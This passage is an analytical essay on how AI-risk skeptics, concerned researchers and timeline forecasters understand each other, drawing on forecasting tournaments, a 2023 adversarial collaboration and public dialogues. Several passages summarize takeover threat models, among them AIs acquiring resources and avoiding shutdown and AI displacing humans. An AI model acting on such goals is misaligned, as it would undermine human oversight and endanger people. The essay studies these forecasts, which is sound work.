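The two groups did differ on AI. The institute looked at three tests of language models and at when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

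| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes are far from independent, because a general surprise about how fast AI advances would affect them all. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the ratios, which would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor.

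On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Experts may expect quicker progress in whatever technology they study, which in 2022 happened to be right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. If so, their better record on AI is weaker evidence of their knowledge of AI than it appears to be.

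In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave risks closer to the superforecasters' than to the experts'. But the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI progress, which is some reason not to trust the low risk forecasts merely because good predictors of other people made them. Being wrong about a mathematics contest doesn't make someone wrong about extinction, however, since a person could accept that AI will soon be excellent at mathematics and still think it very unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

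The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero for every risk. People who were better at predicting others did tend to give lower risk forecasts, but these two results don't show whether skill at predicting others is related to accuracy. If the correlation between predicting others well and giving high risks were −0.5, and the correlation between accuracy and giving high risks were zero, the correlation between predicting others well and being accurate could still be anything from −0.87 to +0.87.

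In its summary of the review, the Forecasting Research Institute compares participants' accuracy with their risk forecasts but not with how well they predicted each other's forecasts. It could make that comparison now, without waiting until 2030, when the next questions resolve, or until 2100, because the participants predicted each other's forecasts in 2022 and 38 questions have already resolved.

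## Whether AI skeptics and the AI-concerned could state each other's case

Readers of the 2022 tournament's results had two opposite explanations for why so few people had changed their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either explanation is right, the two sides should move closer once they understand each other better.

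The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) described the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The study was not about AI timelines, although one of the skeptics' arguments was that 2100 is too soon.

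### Eleven people on each side

The study was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work out together how to investigate their dispute. The organizers chose 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted 11 people who would probably give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped them recruit AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

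An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The organizers looked for collaborative people who could explain themselves in both groups, so the participants probably understood their opponents better than most members of either camp would.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had more to do because the organizers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and most of them also attended three hour-long question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This directly addressed Alexander's complaint, but did less to address the opposite one, that the experts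 hadn't listened to thoughtful skeptics.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. These calls resembled Rogers's restatement exercise, since the other person could correct a bad summary. But the main published evidence that the groups understood each other comes from a survey at the end, which asked everyone for "the best three arguments put forward by each side".

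### What each side listed

Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers by argument and printed quotations under each one. The tables below show how many people are quoted for each argument. Rosenberg and colleagues don't always quote everyone who made an argument, so the counts are only a rough guide to what each group emphasized.

| Arguments for lower risk | Skeptics quoted | Concerned participants quoted |
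|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Killing everyone is hard | 2 | 5 |
| The case for danger is mostly theory, with little evidence | 2 | 6 |
| There is little reason to think AI will want to harm people | 4 | 0 |
| People will probably keep AI under control | 3 | 2 |
| 2100 is too soon | 5 | 0 |

The table for higher risk includes two terms from AI safety. Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals people want it to have. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

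| Arguments for higher risk | Concerned participants quoted | Skeptics quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | 1 | 0 |
| Past cases are a poor guide to something this new | 2 | 3 |
| AI is progressing fast | 2 | 4 |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment is hard | 4 | 3 |
| Developers have incentives to rush | 3 | 2 |
| Powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky | 0 | 1 |
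| The worst case calls for caution even if it is unlikely | 0 | 2 |

The skeptics did well, naming five of the concerned group's six arguments and giving them roughly the same emphasis. The concerned group named four of the skeptics' six, but with a different emphasis. They most often credited the skeptics with two arguments, one about theory and one about the difficulty of killing everyone, but only two skeptics made each one. They mentioned the skeptics' three most common arguments only twice in total.

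The wording of the question may explain some of this. Participants had to give the other side's *best* arguments and had room for only three. Several concerned participants may have thought the difficulty of killing everyone was the skeptics' strongest point while knowing it wasn't their most common one. If so, they were closer to steelmanning than to reporting what skeptics think.

Some of the matches are also weaker than they appear. Five skeptics said that AI could cause extinction only through a long series of events, any of which might fail to happen. Two concerned participants are quoted on this point. Yael wrote only "Extinction looks conjunctive", and Stella wrote that arguments for AI risk often rely on long lines of reasoning without direct evidence. (All the names are aliases.) Stella was describing steps in an argument, not the series of events the skeptics had in mind. Rosenberg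 and colleagues also count Stella's sentence under the heading about theory.

### The arguments that did not match

The skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon is closest to the dispute over timelines. Skeptics wrote that human-level AI is harder than experts think, that current designs may not lead to it, and that new technology takes time to deploy. The researchers' summary of what the concerned group credited to the skeptics includes nothing like this.

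The concerned participants did give at least part of the skeptics' argument in their answers, some of which Rosenberg and colleagues quote elsewhere. Quentin thought the skeptics' "most interesting and helpful point" was how long it might take to fit AI into the economy. Zoe made much the same point about turning laboratory demonstrations into products, and Xander noted that comparisons with the human brain might understate how hard AI is to build. The researchers' own summary therefore makes the concerned group look less informed than they were.

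The argument about what AI will want is a similar case. Yael wrote that there might be no point in killing everybody, and Zoe wrote that doing so would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. Rosenberg and colleagues classed both remarks as arguments about the difficulty of killing everyone. The skeptics made a broader point about what AI will want. Claire, for example, thought an AI was as likely to be benevolent as malevolent.

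In the other direction, skeptics credited the concerned group with a precautionary argument that its members rarely gave. Claire wrote that nobody knows what advanced AI could do, so we should plan for the absolute worst. That is a reason to take a small risk seriously, but it doesn't explain why anyone would put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can accept the argument without changing the number, and several skeptics did say that even their own forecasts were worryingly high. They may have credited their opponents with the argument for concern that they found most convincing themselves.

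The skeptics also left out the concerned group's claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Only Yael is quoted making it in the survey, but Wesley had told the skeptic Blake in a call that very few of the ways things could go leave humans alive. The claim reverses the skeptics' most common argument, that many things must happen for humanity to die out. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival does. A skeptic who knows every other argument on the list but misses this one could find the concerned group's numbers baffling.

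### How the answers might do with blind judges

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each group "had a good model" of what the other thought. But they compared the lists themselves, knowing who had written what, instead of using blind judges as an ideological Turing test would.

Some of the answers might have passed an ideological Turing test. Blake, a skeptic, wrote the concerned group's case in character, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their attachment to irrelevant base rates. Eve, another skeptic, would probably have had more trouble, because Eve's answer described instrumental convergence as "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions", which is how a doubtful outsider would put it. Flint, also a skeptic, wrote about "super-sentient" AI, but the concerned participants' own answers in the lists are about intelligence, goals and control, and none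 mentions sentience.

Stella might have failed for the opposite reason. One of Stella's arguments for the skeptics was that if AI improves smoothly, no single system will be far ahead of the rest, and the others may have good reasons to stop any one system from overturning the existing order. The skeptic Kim had made a related point in one line, that AIs that want to survive will try to prevent deadly new ones. Stella's version is much more developed, and judges might have noticed that no skeptic in the study argued quite like that.

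The organizers could still run such a test, because they have both groups' answers for both sides. With only 11 writers in each group, it would be imprecise. If the share of judges who accepted each writer varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the gap between real members and imitators would extend about 18 points in each direction. The test could then detect bad imitations, but it couldn't show that good ones were indistinguishable from real members' answers.

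### How far the forecasts moved, and why

Whatever the participants learned about each other, it did not bring their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 much closer:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

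(The lowest forecast at the start was a typing error.)

Even this movement is weak evidence of persuasion. With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same person held that position at the start and end, so the whole drop from 25% to 20% is one person's revision. This participant attributed the change to people having reacted to AI risk more seriously in the past couple of months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. The rise in the skeptics' median also corresponds to one person's revision, while the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

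Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including the one at the median, cited regulation or the public response. These reasons fit the skeptics' argument that people would react to the danger, but two of the three credited recent events and the third further thought about regulation. A fourth had found humans' record of driving related species to extinction less bleak than expected, and another gave no reason.

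The sixth person went from 65% to 55% and did credit the discussions, along with the short forecasting exercises. The forecast fell because these had led the person to put more weight on futures in which AI takes over without humans promptly dying out, not because the person now expected humans to stay in charge.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence with someone who was more worried than expected, but later lowered it below its starting point because they thought regulation would slow AI down. Another, who had previously cut their forecast, doubled it only because most other people's were higher.

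The largest real change in log odds came from a skeptic who raised their forecast from one in a hundred million to one in a million. This person thought there was about a 50% chance they would change their forecast by 2030, almost certainly upward. That implied the forecast was already too low, so they multiplied it by ten. They later raised it again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic", and neither increase required them to understand the concerned group any better.

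Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Collaborators can often run new studies together. The forecasters had no such results to look at, so we should probably expect their beliefs to change less.

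### Was misunderstanding the cause?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. They call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

They have a good answer to Alexander. After a median of 80 hours, a reading list and three sessions with specialists, these skeptics had clearly encountered the case for AI risk. Some could also explain why it had not persuaded them. Gus wrote that they had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence but had learned in college to be very skeptical of thought experiments. More exposure to the same arguments would probably not have changed Gus's mind.

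"Strong" still seems too strong to me as a description of the evidence about understanding.

The survey came only at the end, so it can't show whether the participants understood each other better than before. If they could have written the same lists in March, the eight weeks removed no misunderstanding, and the lack of movement is weak evidence of what would happen if something did remove it. The 22 participants were also unusually able and cooperative, so their results don't show that the wider camps understand each other.

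The organizers also did not directly ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them, only for a general opinion of the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. A person can enjoy working with someone who misunderstands them, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether the groups understood each other. Some participants volunteered in their comments that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups "often talk past each other".

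They also concede that there may be "a relevant level of understanding that is deeper than being able to summarize" arguments, and that it may take longer to reach. This deeper understanding resembles Hannon's empathetic understanding.

Flint knew that the concerned group worried about an AI that would destroy people for the atoms they are made of, but described such an AI as "mindless". Gus similarly thought that the argument seemed to require a stupid superintelligence. The concerned participants didn't think the AI would have to be stupid. Vincent described one that could kill most people and whose only goal might be to add money to a bank account. On this view, an AI can be very good at reaching a goal that isn't sensible. A list of three arguments doesn't show whether Flint and Gus understood this view and rejected it, or never saw why the other side didn't find the scenario absurd.

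### Neither side had to predict the other's numbers

The survey also doesn't show how much weight people thought their opponents put on each argument. The organizers could have learned something about this by asking each group to predict the other's forecasts, as in the 2022 tournament, but the report lists no forecasting question of this kind.

Two questions come close to testing this, because they are about whether people on one side will change their minds by 2030. The first is whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament will by then put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's median answer was 30%, while the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, said 5%. The second is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will halve their estimates of the risk. The concerned group, which is the researchers' own side, gave this a 20% chance,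 and the skeptics gave it 3%. These predictions can be scored in 2030, but the scores will depend on what happens in AI as well as on how well each group knows the other.

An appendix to the report has tables of how each group "expects" the other to update, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated these expectations without asking either group to predict the other's conclusions. For each possible event, they combined one group's probability that it would happen with what the other group had said it would conclude if it did.

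Participants could see other people's forecasts on the project's website, so a question about a related event would have been a better test than the main question. For example, the organizers asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. An AI could do that without hunting down the last survivors, so the difficulty of killing everyone matters much less here. If that difficulty were the skeptics' main reason for low forecasts, their answer should have been close to the concerned group's 32%.

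The skeptics said 1%. The gap between the groups was 3.8 in log odds. Their gap on existential catastrophe was 5.3 at the end of the study, so about 70% of the 5.3 gap remained. Five concerned participants had named the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the skeptics' best arguments. If the organizers had asked those five to predict the skeptics' answer to the 60% question, they would have learned whether any of the five had mistaken this argument for the skeptics' main one.

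## What is known about short- and long-timeline forecasters

The 2023 study was about risk, but its participants also answered two questions about when AI would reach certain milestones. The concerned group and the skeptics gave nearly the same answer to one question but differed by four centuries on the other. The rest of the evidence on how the timeline camps see each other comes from the 2022 tournament and a few public exchanges between well-known forecasters.

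### One milestone in common and another 405 years apart

Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI whose cognitive performance exceeds that of humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Participants also estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals at the time of the study. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

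Some of the 405-year gap could come from disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. The first question could have hidden this disagreement because 2100 was so far away. A forecaster who expects powerful AI around 2035 and another who expects it around 2080 can both give it a 90% chance by 2100. But if we treat each group as a single person, the skeptics' median date for powerful AI was no later than 2100, and the concerned group's was no earlier than 2023, when they answered. Those dates are at most 77 years apart, so at least 328 of the 405 years must come from what each group expected to happen after powerful AI arrived.

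The skeptics apparently expected a long period in which AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work but people still run the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. Neither argument conflicts with a 90% chance of powerful AI, because the definition of powerful AI covers only cognitive performance and leaves out up to 5% of domains. The concerned group seems to have expected power to pass to AI fairly soon after AI became better than people at thinking.

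The exact size of the gap between the groups' median dates means little, because each group had only 11 people and a difference of ten percentage points in a forecast can move its median by centuries. For example, a skeptic who gives displacement a 40% chance by 2150 and another ten percentage points over the following 300 years has a median of 2450. If the same skeptic had said 50% by 2150, the median would have been 2150.

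If the organizers had asked each group to predict the other's answer about powerful AI, anyone who assumed the other side agreed with them would have been almost exactly right. Someone who knew the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon might have guessed a low number and done worse. The skeptics meant too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and most of them still expected powerful AI by then. The question about displacement would have been a much better test.

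### The superforecasters' several timelines

In the 2022 tournament, the dates depended just as much on the milestone. The superforecasters' median of 2060 was for "advanced AI", which meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to trip it up, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. Participants also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. After the tournament, many of them answered a survey with its own definitions. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports.

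| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that year | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% |
| A year of more than 15% economic growth by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 16% |

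The superforecasters gave later dates than the experts on every question, but anyone predicting "the superforecasters' timeline" would need to know which forecast was meant. Linear interpolation between their answers to the Bostrom question gives about a 42% chance by 2070, but in the survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by that year. The survey set a higher bar, requiring AI to be a cheap and full substitute for human labor or to change the world about as much. More than twice as many superforecasters also answered the survey, so the two groups only partly overlapped.

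Participants also gave inconsistent answers. In the survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The AI specialists' median forecast for explosive growth was 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. No one person could consistently hold both forecasts, though group medians can differ in this way. Because of such inconsistencies, an opponent may understand a group like this well and still mispredict its answers.

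Each team summarized the arguments its members had made. Participants arguing for shorter timelines cited impressive recent progress, the chance that larger models would keep improving predictably, and possible help from quantum computing. Those who expected AI later replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years. They suspected that progress would require new breakthroughs, that training data would run short, or that the last part would be the hardest. They also pointed to the poor record of past AI predictions. Participants disagreed about generalization, which some considered a serious obstacle, while others were impressed by Gato, a DeepMind system that could do many different tasks. Both sides cited war, which could start an arms race or cause delays. Since the teams wrote these summaries together, we can't tell whether a member with short timelines could have written the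 case for long ones without help.

### Guesses and corrections

In conversation, people can find out immediately that they have misunderstood the other person's view. In the transcripts of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), the dispute was mainly over how abruptly AI would improve. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected fairly continuous progress, told Eliezer Yudkowsky that he seemed to be overestimating the size of the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano then asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction of what a graph of chess engines' quality over time looks like, and whether the switch to neural networks shows up as a noticeable jump.

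This was a good way to make a vague disagreement precise, because anyone can look up how good chess engines were. But to test how well Christiano understood Yudkowsky's view of technology, Christiano would have had to sketch the graph he expected Yudkowsky to draw. In a later installment, Bensinger could state a premise of the case for gradual progress, that innovations almost always have little impact, but said he was confused about its role in the argument. Whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason about science as well as people do, without enormous computing power, seemed to him to be simply a fact about the world.

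The most useful exchange about dates is *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation from November 2023, moderated by Oliver Habryka. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median forecast of 4 years until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, gave 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

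Kokotajlo said he didn't yet understand Erdil's views very well but had a lot to say about Cotra's. He thought he and Cotra differed because he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain and doubted that AI would need vast amounts of training on long tasks. Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. He had therefore been arguing against a position she had already revised, even though he knew her work well and used her model as his starting point.

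The remaining disagreement between Cotra and Kokotajlo was less clear-cut. Cotra thought that AI was still poor at learning new things from a few examples and too prone to errors on unusual inputs. She didn't consider either problem fatal, but expected each to require larger models or more tinkering. Kokotajlo said they seemed to "agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and she basically agreed. She gave his scenario about a 25% chance and he gave it 50%. She called this difference one bit of evidence, though it is nearer 1.6 bits because the odds differ by a factor of three. She pointed out that it is easy to find that much evidence somewhere and hard to argue about whether it is that strong.

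Habryka wrongly guessed that Erdil relied on broad rules of thumb, such as the stock market's apparent lack of concern. Erdil said he didn't put much weight on the market, because it is hard to know what prices would look like if investors did expect AGI soon. He disagreed with Cotra and Kokotajlo because he gave only a 50% chance that their models, which forecast AI mainly from computing power, captured most of what matters. If he were sure of those models, he would roughly agree with Cotra.

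Here is a rough version of his reasoning. Suppose Cotra gives AI an 85% chance of being able to do the remote jobs within 40 years. Erdil gives her forecast half the weight. For his overall chance to come out at 50%, he must give AI only about a 15% chance in the case where the models are wrong:

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%

The disagreement with him is therefore mostly about how far to trust such models, rather than how much computing power AGI needs.

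Habryka also guessed that Cotra expected AI to get good at transferring skills to very different situations, probably within a few years and very likely within ten. For example, an AI trained on platform games might play a decent first-person shooter after an hour. Cotra said she was unsure and leaned slightly toward no, which he found "really surprising". She and Erdil both doubted that AI would soon have this ability, which someone who knew only their forecast dates might not have guessed. Erdil took that as a major reason to expect slow progress, whereas Cotra thought AI could speed up AI research without it if companies trained AI directly for that work.

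Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra and Erdil would allow for unexpected delays by multiplying the time remaining, while he would just add about three years. Erdil confirmed that this was true of him. Kokotajlo said he thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. He also challenged Erdil to explain why routine engineering would take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that 30 years was only his median. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

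### What would change their minds

At the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI advances stage by stage until superintelligence arrives in late 2026. All three then gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if each stage happened on time.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
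| 2. Late 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: AI reportedly doubles the productivity of AI researchers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts start 2.75 apart in log odds. Both forecasters consider each of the four stages evidence for short timelines, or at least not evidence against them, but after all four their forecasts are 3.04 apart. If events had gone exactly as Kokotajlo described for two years, both forecasts would have risen without getting closer together.

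The agreement at stage 5 surprised Cotra, who had expected Erdil to share her doubts about whether an AI that can do research can do everything else. When she asked, he explained that he had read the stage as meaning that AI could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. If it could do only the research, he said, his estimate would be far below 95% and might barely move from 30%. Without her question, readers could have concluded from the table that automated AI research would settle the argument. The similar numbers reflected different expectations, as the 90% and 88% did in the 2023 study.

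Erdil warned that the stages were too vague to tell easily whether they had happened. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months late. Another reader had mistaken the scenario for Kokotajlo's prediction and found it too aggressive. Kokotajlo replied that it was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast.

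Kokotajlo also tried to predict what would change a critic's mind. One reader had argued that language models lacked long-term memory and couldn't do exploratory work, so they wouldn't soon manage week-long projects. Kokotajlo asked for that reader's probabilities at each stage and guessed that stage 2 would change them most, because it would show that companies knew how to train models to work continuously.

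### A statement that both sides signed

Two years later, members of two camps looked for agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, wrote it with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. The magazine Asterisk published the essay that November. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed.

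They agreed that AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

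They disagree about what these events would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team also sees a gap between benchmarks and real work, but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. They also imagine strong AGI differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think it depends on the system's environment as well as the system itself, so nobody could build it in a laboratory just by making models larger. The system would have to learn from the world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

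This version of the claim is easier to argue with than the one in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's rebuttal of six theses it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan. One of the six is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The rebuttal responds to an earlier article, so this may be a fair summary of how the claim looked to outsiders. But judges in an ideological Turing test would probably recognize someone who wrote it as an outsider. It also leaves out learning from the world, the part of the argument that would explain a late date.

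The joint essay doesn't show that either side could have stated the other's view without help. Nicholas Carlini, who organized the effort, drafted it from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. Each side could therefore correct the passages about itself. For example, the *AI 2027* team added a note to the claim that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, saying that it might stop being one somewhat earlier.

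Kapoor and colleagues also said they were working on measures that would show early which future was coming. A later attempt at common ground, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), dealt with what to do about AGI rather than when to expect it.

### What conversation can replace

None of these exchanges was a blind ideological Turing test, and no participant was scored on predicting the other camp's numbers. The 2022 tournament may have come closer. If its reciprocal scoring covered the date of advanced AI, the Forecasting Research Institute already has the superforecasters' and experts' predictions of each other's dates and could score them now. However, the two groups are not quite opposing camps, since their intervals for that date overlapped by more than 60 years.

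Conversation is better than either test for finding out where a person has misunderstood someone else's view. A judge who rejects an essay doesn't tell the writer which sentence was wrong, and someone who mispredicted Erdil's median wouldn't have learned from the error that he distrusted a whole class of models. Cotra found out why his 95% was so high by asking him.

But we can't tell from these conversations how often forecasters get each other wrong. The examples come from a few people who had agreed to talk, and who may have let small errors pass to keep the discussion moving. Habryka also showed everyone the three forecasts at the start of the 2023 dialogue, so nobody had to guess them as a contestant would. If each person had first spent five minutes writing down guesses at the other two's medians and main reasons, the guesses could have been scored as a small test. They could have done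 the same before revealing their answers to the six-stage scenario, which would have put a number on Cotra's surprise.

### Pictures that go out of date

Kokotajlo's mistake about Cotra is probably common, because forecasters keep changing their minds. Kokotajlo still said 2027, but by early 2025 Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil had cut his median wait from 40 years to 30, which moved the date from about 2063 to about 2055.

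When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median dates for strong AGI of three short-timeline forecasters, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the joint essay that November, according to Asterisk, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Lifland and his colleagues have since sharply shortened their forecasts. A skeptic who had seen the November dates could reasonably have expected even later ones a year on. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from Lifland's team gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The agreement that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029 may no longer hold even within their team.

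A short-timeline forecaster who still thinks superforecasters doubt AGI will arrive by 2070 is also out of date. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. On the institute's panel in 2026, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, assuming it comes this century. The definitions and the people differ, so the true change is uncertain.

An organizer who wants to test understanding should collect the camps' own forecasts in the same week as the predictions. Otherwise a contestant may lose points for missing a blog post. It would also help to give contestants the other camp's forecasts from a year earlier and ask them to predict the current ones. They would then have to judge which of the year's events the other camp took seriously and how much those events changed its forecasts.

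## Whether a failure to understand points to an unidentified crux

When Habryka guessed wrong about Erdil, he learned that Erdil distrusted AI forecasts based on computing power, which explained much of why Erdil expected AI to take so long. More generally, when people can't predict each other's forecasts, there might be an unidentified crux that drives their disagreement although neither side has named it. Habryka's mistake was about timelines, but most of the evidence on this question comes from the 2023 study and concerns the risk of an AI catastrophe.

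### The argument in four premises

Suppose Dev guesses that Clara's median for AI that beats experts at everything is 2040, when it is really 2055. The argument that they have an unidentified crux goes like this:

1. If Dev knew every proposition that Clara's forecast depends on, how confident she is of each, and how she combines them, he could calculate her forecast.
2. He got it wrong, so he is missing something.
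3. Whatever he is missing would change his mind or hers about when AI will arrive.
4. Nobody has named it.

The claim that Dev could calculate Clara's forecast assumes that Clara calculated it herself, and many forecasters don't calculate theirs. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2%. This person then worked through the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk into steps and got 0.002%. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 is so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Even then they cut their forecast only to 0.1%, about 50 times what their own answers implied. An opponent who knew all those answers would have predicted 0.002% and been wrong, without overlooking anything about AI.

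If Clara did calculate her forecast, Dev's mistake shows that he lacks something he would need to reproduce it. But what he lacks could be a number. He may already know her argument from slow feedback but underestimate how confident she is in it.

What Dev is missing also needn't change anyone's mind. Perhaps Clara doesn't count an AI as beating experts at everything until it can perform surgery, and Dev didn't know that. Once she tells him, he can predict her date, but neither has a reason to change their own forecast. A proposition can also matter to only one side. In the 2023 study, the median participant in each group saw a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most careful thinkers accept. If there were one, the concerned group's median forecast would have fallen from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' would not have changed. A concerned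 participant who learned this could predict the skeptics better, but still couldn't use the proposition to persuade them.

Someone may have already named the crux without Dev hearing about it. Clara could have published her argument years ago. Similarly, Erdil already knew that he distrusted those models, and only Habryka was surprised. Before concluding that a crux is unidentified, an organizer should show Clara the failed prediction and ask her what Dev left out. If she can say, the crux was already known and Dev had missed it.

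### A forecast that did not follow from its reasons

One conversation in the 2023 study nearly satisfies all four premises. On a video call, Wesley, from the concerned group, tried to work out why Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at only about one in a thousand.

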